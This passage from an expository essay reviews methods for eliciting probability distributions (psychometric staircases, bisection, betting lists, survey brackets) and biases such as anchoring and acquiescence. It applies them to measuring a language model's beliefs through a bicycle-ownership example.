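Kontsevich and Tyler's psi method, from 1999, estimates both the threshold and the slope. It keeps a probability for every combination of the two on a grid. A set of simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used 79 possible thresholds and 12 possible slopes, for a total of 948 curves. Before each trial, psi calculates how likely a yes and a no are for each available stimulus, and what the probabilities on the grid would be after either answer. From these it calculates the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty that would remain after the answer. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the grid. Psi then presents the stimulus with the lowest expected entropy.

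Estimating the slope takes far more trials than estimating the threshold. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain*, which describes a more flexible relative of psi, gives figures of about 30 trials for the threshold and 500 for the slope, each to within 2 decibels. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* recommends fixing the slope when trials are scarce, for example when testing small children's depth vision.

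Yes-or-no questions can need fewer answers than these figures suggest. McKee, Klein and Teller (1985), in *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions*, found that thresholds from two-interval experiments are about twice as variable as those from yes-or-no experiments. To estimate both location and spread, Levitt recommends, as a compromise, asking one standard deviation either side of the response curve's middle, where the 15.9% and 84.1% rules settle. If the bicycle model's response curve is a cumulative normal with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points and no guesses or lapses, then by standard theory about 230 answers split between those two points would give a standard error of 2.2 points for both the median and the standard deviation.

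Levitt's listeners fell well short of that ideal. Five people heard speech through headphones, with a small delay between the ears, and said whether it came from the left or the right. Levitt estimated the spread of each response curve as half the distance between its 15.9% and 84.1% points. The average spread was 13.5 microseconds, but estimates from single tests of about 76 trials varied around their own averages with a standard deviation of 4.7 microseconds, or 35% of the average spread. At this rate, reducing the error to 10% would take about 900 trials.

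Kaernbach shows in *Slope bias of psychometric functions derived from adaptive data* that fitting a slope to answers collected during a staircase, which would save trials, gives biased slopes. He attributes the bias to the way each level depends on earlier answers. Suppose the chance of a yes at some level is 50%, and the questioner moves to another level after a yes but asks once more at the same level after a no. Half of all runs will record a 100% share of yes answers at that level, a quarter will record 50%, and a quarter 0%. The average recorded share is therefore 62.5%, higher than the true 50%.

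All these methods fail badly if the chance of a yes doesn't keep rising. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated observers whose performance peaks and then declines, as happens in some tests of depth vision. Constant stimuli, psi and several related methods produced median errors above 4,000% when they assumed a rising curve. A language model whose answers change oddly around round numbers could cause similar problems.

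Allowing for a decline fixed this but created the risk of finding a threshold where none existed. When the simulated observer answered completely at random, the method of constant stimuli found a measurable threshold in more than half of the tests, and psi did so in over a fifth. Psi-marginal, a variant that can estimate the lapse rate alongside the threshold and slope, did so in only about 4% of tests with 60 trials and in almost none with 120.

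### What a single lapse can do

Wichmann and Hill show how sensitive a fitted slope is to lapses. Their hypothetical observer has completed all but the last trial of six blocks of 50 and has made no mistakes at the strongest stimulus. The fitted slope is 1.045. On the last trial, also at the strongest stimulus, the observer blinks, guesses, and gets it wrong. If the lapse rate is fixed at zero, the slope falls to 0.560. A curve that reaches 100% makes an error at full strength almost impossible, so the whole curve has to flatten to fit the error. If the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 6%, the slope is 1.062, close to its original value.

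That example is deliberately extreme. In simulations with more ordinary choices of stimuli, Wichmann and Hill found that ignoring lapses made the slope up to 30% too shallow. More trials did not reduce this bias and only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. Assuming a small fixed lapse rate worked only if it was within about one percentage point of the true rate. Letting the rate vary removed most of the bias, although 120 trials were still too few for reliable estimates under some choices of stimuli.

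A curve that is too shallow makes the model look less confident than it is, and so do staircases aimed at the tails. Suppose the bicycle model answers at random in a tenth of runs, so that γ and λ are both 0.05. The share of yes answers is then 0.05 + 0.9 F(x). A staircase aimed at 10% yes settles where F(x) = 0.056, and one aimed at 90% settles where F(x) = 0.944. The questioner will report the range between these points as an 80% interval, but it holds 89% of the model's probability. A staircase aimed at 4% will never settle, because the share of yes answers never gets that low.

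Wichmann and Hill's remedy only partly transfers. They found that the fitted lapse rate is usually a poor estimate of the true one, which they could accept because they wanted only the threshold and slope. Recovering the tails of a belief distribution requires a good estimate, since a 5% share of yes answers at a low value could be real probability or just lapses. A questioner can estimate the lapse rate by asking the model questions with known answers. For example, any no to "Is ownership at or below 100%?" is a lapse, and the question can be repeated hundreds of times. The estimate is useful only if the model lapses equally often on harder questions.

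### Interleaving

Human observers may notice the rule behind a staircase, anticipate the next stimulus and adjust their answers. The standard precaution is to run two or more staircases at once and pick at random which one supplies the next trial. Levitt suggests pairing targets on opposite sides of 50%, such as 29.3% and 70.7%, so that yes and no answers are about equally common.

Interleaving can also measure how much one answer affects the next. Levitt runs two identical staircases, using one for the trial after each yes and the other for the trial after each no. If earlier answers have no influence, both should settle at the same level, apart from sampling error. For one listener detecting a faint tone, the data implied a gap of roughly 1 decibel between the two levels. Usefully, this check measures the influence in the same units as the threshold.

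A questioner who asks a language model each question in a fresh context doesn't need to interleave staircases. If all the questions must be asked in one conversation, Levitt's paired staircases would show how many percentage points the previous answer shifts the model's estimate of bicycle ownership.

### What the slope measures

In perception research, the slope of the psychometric function usually measures noise in the observer. *The Random Step Method for Measuring the Point of Subjective Equality* treats a very steep slope and a very low noise level as the same thing. The tone has a definite strength on each trial, and the listener's answers vary because the sensation varies. A gradual curve therefore means that the listener can't reliably tell nearby strengths apart, not that they hold a spread of beliefs.

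A staircase run on value questions therefore recovers a response curve, but very different beliefs can produce the same curve. Suppose a model puts all its probability on an ownership figure of exactly 50%, but the figure it uses varies randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points. It will answer yes to "Is it at or below 35?" about 25% of the time and to "Is it at or below 65?" about 75% of the time, just like a model that draws from the bicycle distribution. The two models would still accept different bets, since the first should bet at almost any odds that the figure is below 60. Greedy decoding can cause the opposite mismatch by making a wide distribution look like a single value. To read the response curve as a belief distribution, we also need an argument from outside the staircase procedure that the model's answers vary in proportion to its beliefs.

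Chance questions need a weaker assumption. If the questioner keeps x at 35 and varies p, the slope can come entirely from noise, as in perception, and a simple staircase still finds F(35) = 0.25 as long as the noise is symmetric and the model doesn't favour one answer. Rules with other targets would bias the estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a staircase that settles where the model says yes 70.7% of the time will return 0.223 instead of 0.25.

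## How well has bisection worked with human experts?

Decision analysts can measure the width of an expert's belief distribution without relying on noise in the answers. They find the median with above-or-below questions, then ask the same kind of question about each half of the range. Howard Raiffa described this method in the textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968). *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) explains how analysts at the Stanford Research Institute interviewed experts. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, guidance from the British defence laboratory Dstl, lists bisection among four techniques for questioning a single expert.

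### Halving the range

In the bicycle example, the interviewer asks whether ownership is more likely to be above or below some figure, and moves the figure until the expert can't choose. That happens at 50, the median. The interviewer then says, "Suppose it is below 50. Is it above or below 30?" The expert answers "above", and after a few more figures can't choose at 35. Half of the 50% below the median is 25%, so 35 is the 25% quantile. Supposing that ownership is above 50 leads to 65, the 75% quantile, in the same way. A third round brings the total to seven quantiles, and k rounds give 2^k − 1.

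The expert gives only best guesses, never probabilities. Ordinary value questions can't distinguish the bicycle model from the far more confident one whose 10% quantile is 48, but a single conditional question can. If both are asked to suppose that ownership is below 50 and then whether it is above 45, the confident model will answer yes and the bicycle model will answer no. Repeated halving can approximate any quantile as closely as the interviewer likes, provided the respondent reasons correctly from the supposition, which a language model may not do.

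*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) uses a bet instead of a conditional "suppose" question. The expert has one betting chip and a hypothetical prize of $1,000. After finding the median, the interviewer asks the expert to bet on one of two ranges, which in the bicycle example would be "below 35" and "35 to 50". Both questions compare the same two probabilities, so a consistent expert gives the same answer to each.

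Mistakes in one round carry over to the next. Suppose the expert gives 53 as the median, but 53 is really the 55% point. Even if all the later answers are accurate, the lower "quartile" will be the 27.5% point and the upper one the 77.5% point. If every halving in the lower part is off in the same way, the errors compound, so the "25% quantile" is really the 30.25% point and the "12.5% quantile" is the 16.6% point.

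As a final check, Staël von Holstein and Matheson ask whether the expert would rather bet on the range between the quartiles or on everything outside it. A preference for either reveals an inconsistency. But the check can't detect a wrong median if the later halvings are accurate, because each halving puts equal probability inside and outside the range. For example, if the stated median is really the expert's 55% point, the stated quartiles fall at the 27.5% and 77.5% points, and the range between them still holds half of the probability.

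The manual advises against continuing bisection past the quartiles, because errors compound. It also advises against starting the interview with the median, because experts tend to reach their quartiles by adjusting from the median and adjust too little, which makes the distribution too narrow. It therefore recommends starting with other questions and using bisection as a check.

Checking can also make calibration worse. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a study in which Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to make sure that the range between their quartiles held half of the probability. Most of the students' changes narrowed the range. The final ranges contained only 25% of the true values instead of half, and 47% of the true values fell outside the ranges that should have held 98%.

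### Fixing the value or fixing the probability

An interviewer can also reverse the halving method by fixing a value and searching for its probability. For this, Staël von Holstein and Matheson use a probability wheel, a disc with a blue sector, an orange sector and a fixed pointer. The expert chooses between betting that ownership is at or below 35% and betting that the spinning wheel will stop with the pointer on orange. Each choice is a visual form of a chance question. The interviewer adjusts the amount of orange until the expert is indifferent between the bets. In the bicycle example, this happens when orange covers a quarter of the wheel. The wheel works best for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because people have trouble comparing very small sectors. For rare events, the manual suggests comparisons such as ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

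Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards tested how much the question format matters. As Lichtenstein and colleagues report, five groups of seven to nine students answered questions about 20 unknown quantities. Two groups saw fixed probabilities from 1% to 99%, or the equivalent odds, and gave a matching value for each. The other three groups saw five fixed values for each quantity and judged how likely the true value was to exceed each one. For example, they might give the probability that Canada's population exceeded 25 million in 1973.

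| What the students gave | Truths between the quartiles | Truths outside the 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| Values for fixed probabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Values for fixed odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities for fixed values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds for fixed values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale for fixed values | 31% | 20% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 2% |

Fixed values look much better in the tails, except in the version with a logarithmic scale. But a follow-up study, *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions* (Fujii, Seaver and Edwards, 1977), gives a reason to doubt that people understood the tails better in this format. In the study, 66 undergraduates answered questions about unknown percentages. Some gave values for fixed odds, and about 33% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. Others said whether the true value was above or below each of five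 fixed percentages and gave odds for each answer. Only 4 to 6% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges.

A student could miss in this second way only by giving odds of at least 99 to 1 on the wrong side of the true value, so a student who never went beyond 50 to 1 could not miss, however little they knew. Fujii and colleagues suggest that a general reluctance to give extreme answers explains the results in both formats, because it also pulls the 1% and 99% quantiles too close together when people have to give values. Fixing the values did not improve calibration in the middle of the distribution, where the range between the quartiles contained 26 to 32% of the true values, compared with 35% when students gave values for fixed odds.

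Fixed values did reduce another inconsistency. Fujii and colleagues asked about each percentage in two opposite ways, such as the share of Californians who live in Los Angeles County and the share who don't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for one item, the medians from students who gave values were 51% and 32%. Answers from students who gave values were too low across the whole distribution for 14 of the 18 items, compared with only five when the values were fixed. A questioner could cancel some of the error by averaging the two wordings.

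Later comparisons found smaller differences. *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992) studied scientists and engineers who were helping assess the risks of nuclear power stations. After training, the experts gave distributions for almanac facts, either by bisection or by judging the probabilities of fixed values. The distributions from bisection were slightly better calibrated. Hora and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier studies to different ways of obtaining the ends of the distribution, which is also where the students' results differed most.

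In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, a 2008 experiment by Ali Abbas and colleagues, people made comparisons in both formats rather than writing down estimates in one. The fixed-value format had a slight but consistent advantage in accuracy, precision and keeping the answers in the right order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, five weather forecasters gave quantiles for the next day's high temperature. Perfect calibration would put 50% of the temperatures between their quartiles, and the actual figures were 45% and 54%. These forecasters were better calibrated than four colleagues who gave probabilities for fixed temperature ranges. They worked with probabilities every day and soon learned the outcomes, so experience may matter more than the format.

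A much larger study also favours fixed probabilities, but on a different measure, the consistency of people's accuracy over time. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates, either by giving values for five fixed probabilities (quantiles) or by dividing 100% among fixed ranges. People's accuracy scores in the first and last forecasting surveys correlated at 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for fixed ranges. Quantiles are therefore better for identifying good forecasters, but a person can be consistently overconfident, so the higher correlation doesn't show better calibration. Some participants also gave quantiles in the wrong order, which suggests that they misunderstood the question.

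### Producing a range and judging one

Psychologists call it *format dependence* when the same person seems overconfident in one format and realistic in another. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman) cites Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) among the studies that found this pattern. People were often fairly realistic when they judged probabilities but extremely overconfident when they had to produce intervals for an unknown quantity. In two experiments, *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) found that the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity.

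Hansson and colleagues explain the difference by *naïve sampling*, the idea that people think of a few cases and treat them as representative. Suppose an expert judges bicycle ownership in a country by recalling four similar countries at random. The share of the four at or below 35% is a noisy estimate of F(35), but it is right on average. The range from the lowest to the highest of n random cases contains an average of (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the probability, which is only 60% for four cases. An expert who reports this range as almost certain to contain the truth will be badly overconfident. A questioner who asks a model for four guesses and treats their range as almost certain makes the same mistake, even if the guesses are random draws from the model's belief distribution.

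If two formats give different curves, it isn't clear which one a faithful method should recover, and people's bets may not resolve the question. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Pitz in which six people gave values that divided their distributions into three equally likely parts. When offered bets on those parts a few days later, they strongly preferred to bet on the middle one, which implied even narrower distributions than they had stated. But in another of Pitz's experiments, only 16% of the true values fell in the middle part, so the stated distributions were already too narrow.

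### What the bets assume

The simplest way to get a probability from a bet is to ask someone how much the bet is worth to them. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains Frank Ramsey's version, in which someone chooses between a guaranteed amount of money and a bet that pays one dollar if an event happens. If the person is indifferent at 25 cents, the probability is 0.25. This assumes that the person maximises expected utility and that the value of money to them is proportional to the amount. If its value grows with the square root of the amount, a person who believes the probability is 0.25 will be indifferent at about 6 cents, and the questioner will infer a probability of about 0.06.

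A binary-choice list removes this problem by offering the same prize for both options in every row. In the bicycle example, option A might always pay $10 if ownership is at or below 35%, while option B pays $10 with a chance of 5% in the first row, 10% in the second, and so on. A respondent with F(35) = 0.25 chooses A in the rows up to 20% and B in the rows from 30%. *Eliciting a Distribution*, a demonstration for experiments, extends this method to a whole distribution. The participant types a probability for each range of values, and the software uses it to fill in that range's list. The software then picks one range and one row at random and pays according to the choice there.

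The respondent's attitude to risk no longer matters, because both options offer the same prize. The list still depends on people preferring the more likely way of winning and not favouring the known odds of option B over the uncertain event. Someone who favours known odds might switch at 20% for "at or below 35" and at 70% for "above 35", which leaves 10% of the probability unaccounted for. Paying for one random row also works only if people treat each row as though it were the only one. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) cites evidence that this condition can fail even for simple choices.

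*Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* shows that, for several known lists, no other method can get the same information under weaker assumptions about preferences. Under broad conditions, scoring rules need assumptions at least as strong as lists do. Some evidence suggests that lists also work better in practice, at least for single events. In *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, Holt and Smith gave people a task with a known correct probability, and a two-stage menu of choices produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than a quadratic scoring rule or a pricing procedure.

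*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* (Baillon, 2008) avoids comparisons with known odds. Two events are *exchangeable* for someone who doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them. If a person would just as soon win $10 when ownership is below 50 as when it is above 50, the two events are equally likely to that person. Both bets concern bicycles, so a preference for known odds can't affect the choice, and Baillon's experiment found no sign of such a preference. But concluding that each event has a probability of one half requires assuming that the person's probabilities add up properly, and the same experiment suggested that they may not. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's check of inside against outside partly tests this assumption.

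Real prizes also give respondents a reason to lie when bets are chained, meaning that each answer determines the next question. A respondent who pretends that the median is 80 might next choose between "below 40" and "40 to 80". In the bicycle example, "40 to 80" has a 57% chance of winning, while an honest respondent would eventually choose between two bets with a 25% chance each. *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, by Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw, describes an experiment designed to test whether people who know about the chaining answer strategically. A model that sees each question in a fresh context can't exploit the chaining.

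Interviewers also have limited time. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes betting as more useful for eliciting a single probability than a whole distribution, because a distribution requires many bets.

### Measuring inflation expectations by comparison

Economists have recovered rough distributions from thousands of people with a short series of choices. Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann (2024), in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, first ask for the lowest and highest inflation a respondent considers possible over the next year. If these are 0% and 20%, the respondent then chooses whether inflation is more likely to be 0 to 10% or 10 to 20%. In the worked example, four choices place the median between 11.25% and 12.5%, and three more choices for each quartile place the quartiles at about 6.7% and 12.4%.

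In November 2024, Kieren and colleagues tried this on about half of 4,018 Americans. The other half used the standard survey format, dividing 100% among ranges chosen by the researchers. The comparisons took an average of 167 seconds, compared with 183 for the standard format. The resulting means correlated at 0.75 with respondents' point forecasts, compared with 0.20 for the standard format. When shown the probability of falling prices that their answers implied, 56% of respondents agreed with it after comparisons and 46% after the standard format. In an earlier British survey, though, ranges centred on each respondent's own forecast gave a higher correlation (0.85) than comparisons did (0.73).

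The comparisons also produced much narrower distributions. American respondents' measured uncertainty averaged 1.30, compared with 3.36 in the standard format. Fixed ranges might make people look too unsure, since Schmidt found that such ranges anchor people's answers. But the comparisons might equally make them look too sure, as the older experiments on producing intervals would suggest. Everyone in each survey forecast the same inflation rate, and that single outcome can't show which format is better calibrated.

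Kieren and colleagues acknowledge that choices become close to random as the dividing point approaches the median, and that an early mistake carries over into the quartiles. They suggest adding a "cannot say" option and finding the median more precisely than the quartiles. The stated minimum and maximum can also introduce error. If someone gives a maximum of 20% but considers anything above 14% very unlikely, spreading the top quarter of the probability evenly up to 20% puts too much of it in the tail. Halving the widest ranges further reduces this error, but it requires more questions and creates more chances for a mistake to carry over.

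## What happens when each question suggests an answer?

A threshold question has to mention a number, and that number can change the belief the questioner wants to measure. The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to produce a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring.

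An ordinary value question introduced the number, so the type of question proposed for recovering a belief distribution is also the standard way to induce this bias.

The two medians give a rough measure of the anchor's effect. Suppose the median would be m without an anchor, and the anchor moves it a fraction α of the way towards the number on the wheel. Then 25 = (1 − α)m + 10α and 45 = (1 − α)m + 65α. Subtracting one equation from the other gives α = 20/55, or about 0.36, so m is about 34.

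Another experiment in the same article is closer to a chance question. One group gave a 10% or 90% quantile for each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the median answers and gave odds that each one exceeded the true value. If the two groups had the same beliefs and no bias, the odds should have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the second group started from the stated value, or from even odds, and adjusted too little. The second group was nevertheless better calibrated. Events that the first group considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time, while events that the second group considered 34% likely on average happened 26% of the time. Anchoring may have partly cancelled the usual overconfidence, which would help calibrated recovery without making the answers more faithful.

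### Would you pay this price?

Economists have studied the problem most closely in contingent valuation, a survey method for things with no market price. For example, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) estimated what US households would pay to prevent another oil spill like the *Exxon Valdez*. Many of these surveys state a price and ask whether the respondent would pay it, as in a referendum.

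In a *single-bounded* survey, each person sees one price, and the researcher varies the price between people. The share who refuse to pay b estimates F(b), the proportion of people who value the good at b or less. F describes how values differ between people, not one person's belief distribution, but the mathematics is the same as for a model that answers each value question from a fresh draw. Each respondent corresponds to a new draw. One answer per person provides little information, and *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that the chance assignment of prices to respondents can noticeably affect the results.

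A *double-bounded* survey adds a follow-up question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower price after a no. The two answers place each respondent in one of four groups.

| Answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| yes, then yes | 1 − F(higher price) |
| yes, then no | F(higher price) − F(first price) |
| no, then yes | F(first price) − F(lower price) |
| no, then no | F(lower price) |

As with current status data, the researcher looks for the curve F with the highest likelihood, usually within a chosen family of distributions. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991), in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, show that in large samples, adding a follow-up question gives more precise estimates than asking one question. For example, suppose that values follow a normal distribution and the first price is at its median. The first question alone gives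 64% of the information about the mean that the exact values would give. Follow-up prices at the quartiles raise this to 86%, so a single-bounded survey would need about 35% more respondents to be as precise.

The gain depends on both answers coming from the same underlying value. A questioner therefore has to ask a language model the follow-up in the same conversation, because the model may draw a new value in a new context. The assumption is doubtful even for people. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values behind the first and second answers were highly correlated but not identical. Treating them as identical can badly distort the estimates.

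### How strongly the starting number pulls

Herriges and Shogren, in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. In their model, someone who values a good at Y and has already seen a first price E compares the follow-up price with

Y* = (1 − α)Y + αE

*A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data* (van Soest and Hurd, 2004) reports that Herriges and Shogren estimated α at 0.36 for improvements in water quality, with a standard error of 0.14. At that value, someone who would pay $100 but first sees a price of $50 will act as if the good were worth $82 and refuse a follow-up price of $90. The wheel of fortune also gave 0.36. The exact match is a coincidence, given the large standard error, but a pull of about a third is common.

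*Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay for Health* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) found a similar effect in an online survey of 1,494 people in Spain. Respondents chose between their current life and a life with perfect health but lower consumption. The first offer cut consumption by a randomly assigned 12.5%, 25% or 50%. Respondents then chose again after a follow-up offer, and finally stated the lowest consumption they would accept in exchange for perfect health. The two choices implied that 46% of respondents would give up more than 25% of their consumption when the first offer was the smallest cut, 60% when it was the middle one and 69% when it was the largest.

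Those shares might partly reflect careless answers, since someone who chooses at random will appear to accept more when the offers are higher. The stated figures are better evidence, because respondents could give any figure. Each additional percentage point in the first offer raised the stated sacrifice by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Burone and Leitner could not distinguish the second offer's effect from zero.

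Household surveys use similar questions about facts, because many people will not or cannot state the value of their assets. *Anchoring Effects in the HRS* (Hurd, 1997) reports that 46% of stock owners in one survey of older Americans gave no figure. Interviewers use *unfolding brackets*, a short series of questions such as "Would it be $25,000 or more?", with a higher threshold after a yes and a lower one after a no. This is a coarse form of bisection. Hurd reports that imputing values from brackets typically explains about 80% of the variation in the logarithm of an asset's value, while personal characteristics alone explain about 20%.

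The results depend on where the series starts. In 1995, interviewers asked 2,662 Americans over 70 and their spouses about their household's spending in the past month, starting each series at one of four amounts chosen at random. Van Soest and Hurd report the resulting distributions.

| Starting amount | Below $500 | Below $1,000 | Below $2,000 | Below $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 17.0% | 57.0% | 86.4% | 98.9% |
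| $1,000 | 11.8% | 41.7% | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| $2,000 | 7.6% | 31.1% | 70.1% | 97.4% |
| $5,000 | 6.4% | 32.2% | 65.2% | 94.1% |

The four groups should have spent nearly the same amount, but Hurd reports an estimated median of about $860 for the group whose questions started at the lowest amount and $1,490 for the group whose questions started at the highest.

Anchoring is weaker when people already have a definite figure in mind. Hurd also analysed an experiment in which homeowners answered bracket questions about the value of their house. In each couple, the partner who knew more about the finances had stated a value earlier in the interview, and the starting amount had no consistent effect on that partner's answers. For the other partners, raising the starting amount from $100,000 to $150,000 increased the median from about $92,000 to $100,000. This makes it harder to recover a belief distribution,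 because the method is most useful when the respondent is uncertain, which is also when anchoring is strongest.

### When anchoring changes the curve

Whether anchoring distorts a single answer depends on how it shifts the model's belief. Suppose a model answers each value question about bicycle ownership from a fresh draw Y, and the threshold x shifts that draw 30% of the way toward x.

In a *contraction*, every draw Y moves 30% of the way towards the threshold x, becoming 0.7Y + 0.3x. The result is above x exactly when Y is, so the share of yes answers is correct, and a questioner who asks each question in a fresh context will recover the right curve.

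Follow-up questions in the same conversation will still get biased answers. If the first threshold is 80 and it continues to influence the answers, the model will compare later thresholds with 0.7Y + 24. It will say that ownership is above 65 whenever Y is above 58.6, which happens 36% of the time instead of 25%. Its median will appear to be 59 instead of 50.

A *shift* moves every value by the same amount. A threshold of 80 pulls the median 30% of the way from 50 to 80, so the whole distribution moves up nine points. Draws that would have fallen between 71 and 80 now exceed the threshold. F(71) is 0.81 by linear interpolation, so the chance of exceeding 80 appears to be 0.19 instead of 0.10. A threshold of 20 shifts the distribution down nine points and exaggerates the lower tail equally.

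| x | True F(x) | F(x) recovered after a contraction | F(x) recovered after a 30% shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

If the median is m and the shift is a fraction s of the distance to the threshold, the recovered value at x is

F(m + (1 − s)(x − m))

This is the true curve stretched around its median by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For a 30% shift the factor is 1.43, so the model's 80% interval appears to run from 7 to 93 instead of 20 to 80. The median is still correct, and the curve still rises smoothly. Someone who asks only one question per context cannot tell this curve from that of a model with wider beliefs.

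A chance question such as "Is the chance that ownership exceeds 80 above 30%?" contains two numbers. In a fresh context, the 30% is relatively harmless. If the model holds a single probability, moving it part of the way towards 30% can't carry it past 30%, so the answer stays the same. The 80 can still shift the model's beliefs about bicycles. With a 30% shift, a series of chance questions about 80 will point to 0.19, and repeating them won't correct the error. Tversky and Kahneman's second group gave the equivalent of 0.25 where 0.10 would have been consistent. A gap that large would take a 50% shift in the bicycle example.

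Van Soest and Hurd give a reason to expect that the stated number won't change first answers. Someone who reasonably treats the number as a hint may move their best guess towards it, but not past it, so their answer to a value question stays the same if they answer with their best guess. This reasoning is weaker when the answer depends on the size of the tail, because a hint that ownership may be near 80 can also raise the probability they give to it being above 80.

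### Are first answers biased?

A contraction doesn't change the first answer, so a bias in first answers suggests another cause. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues found such a bias in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods* (1998). Single yes-or-no questions implied higher average values than open-ended questions did, both for willingness to pay and for estimates of facts. According to van Soest and Hurd's summary of the results, when the number in the question was high, more people said yes to it than gave an open-ended answer above it. But van Soest and Hurd also cite an experiment by Frykblom and Shogren in which students' willingness to pay for a book was the same in both formats.

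Either a shift or noise would explain too many yeses at high numbers. Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998), in *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, propose a model in which people compare the true amount with the stated number plus a random error. These errors make the less common answer more frequent. People say yes too often at high numbers and no too often at low ones, so the recovered distribution is too wide.

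A third possibility is acquiescence, which survey researchers also call yea-saying. It differs from the other two in its pattern, because if "yes" always means the higher side, people who say yes to everything will produce too many yeses at low numbers as well as high ones. Van Soest and Hurd used this difference to test the explanations on the spending data. Their comparison group was randomly chosen and was asked an open-ended question first. Two thirds of this group gave a figure, and the rest answered bracket questions.

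| Amount | Share below it, comparison group | Share below it, first bracket answers | Share below it, after correcting for acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 17.8% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| $1,000 | 49.0% | 41.7% | 51.9% |
| $2,000 | 79.4% | 70.1% | 84.7% |

The bracket answers put too few people below every amount, although the difference at $500 could be chance. The last column comes from a model in which 17.6% of people say yes to any bracket question. Only people whose correct answer is no can make this mistake, so the model predicts that the share of noes will be 82.4% of the true share. For $2,000, it predicts 0.824 × 84.7%, or 69.8%, close to the 70.1% in the data. When van Soest and Hurd also allowed for random wrong answers, they estimated their rate at 1.8%, with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. They concluded that acquiescence could explain the bias in first answers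 without any anchoring. In a companion paper, they let the chance of a mistake depend on how far the true amount is from the starting number, and anchoring plays only a minor role in that model.

Green and colleagues attribute the higher averages to anchoring, but acquiescence would also raise them if "yes" always meant the higher amount. Contraction and acquiescence together are enough to explain the spending data. A shift could still occur in other settings, and a survey of one amount per household is weak evidence of how a threshold affects people's own probabilities.

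In the bicycle example, acquiescence at this rate would make F(80) appear as 0.74 instead of 0.90, and the median as 56 instead of 50. People seem to acquiesce more when they are uncertain. The estimated rate was 14.7% for the partner in charge of the finances and 31.1% for other respondents. People who rated their memory as very good or excellent had a rate of 7.2%, compared with 22.6% for everyone else, though even this difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

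### A change in what the question means

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that people may have good reasons to answer follow-up questions differently. A respondent can take the first price as the real cost of the project, then learn from the second price that the cost isn't fixed. Someone who has agreed to pay $50 may refuse $100 because the government seemed ready to provide the same thing for $50. Someone who has refused $50 may also refuse $25, hoping for a still better offer or suspecting a worse project. On this view, the answers are inconsistent because the respondent's understanding of the offer has changed, and how much they value the project may not have changed.

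After a yes to $50, a pull towards $50 and a suspicion of overcharging both make people more likely to refuse $100. After a no, the pull makes people more likely to accept $25, while bargaining makes them less likely to. A survey can therefore help separate the two explanations by comparing second answers at $25 with the answers of people who see $25 first.

Green and colleagues argue that incentives don't cause the bias in first answers, because they found similar patterns when people estimated facts, where nobody has a reason to bargain. Nobody has a reason to bargain over questions about bicycle ownership either. But people can still take a factual question as a hint. Hurd and colleagues note that education trains people to look in a question for clues to the correct answer. A respondent who says "above 35" and then hears "Is it above 50?" may infer that the questioner knows the figure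 is higher. Decision questions are more susceptible to this, because someone who accepts a bet and is then offered different odds may wonder what the other side knows.

### Reducing the bias

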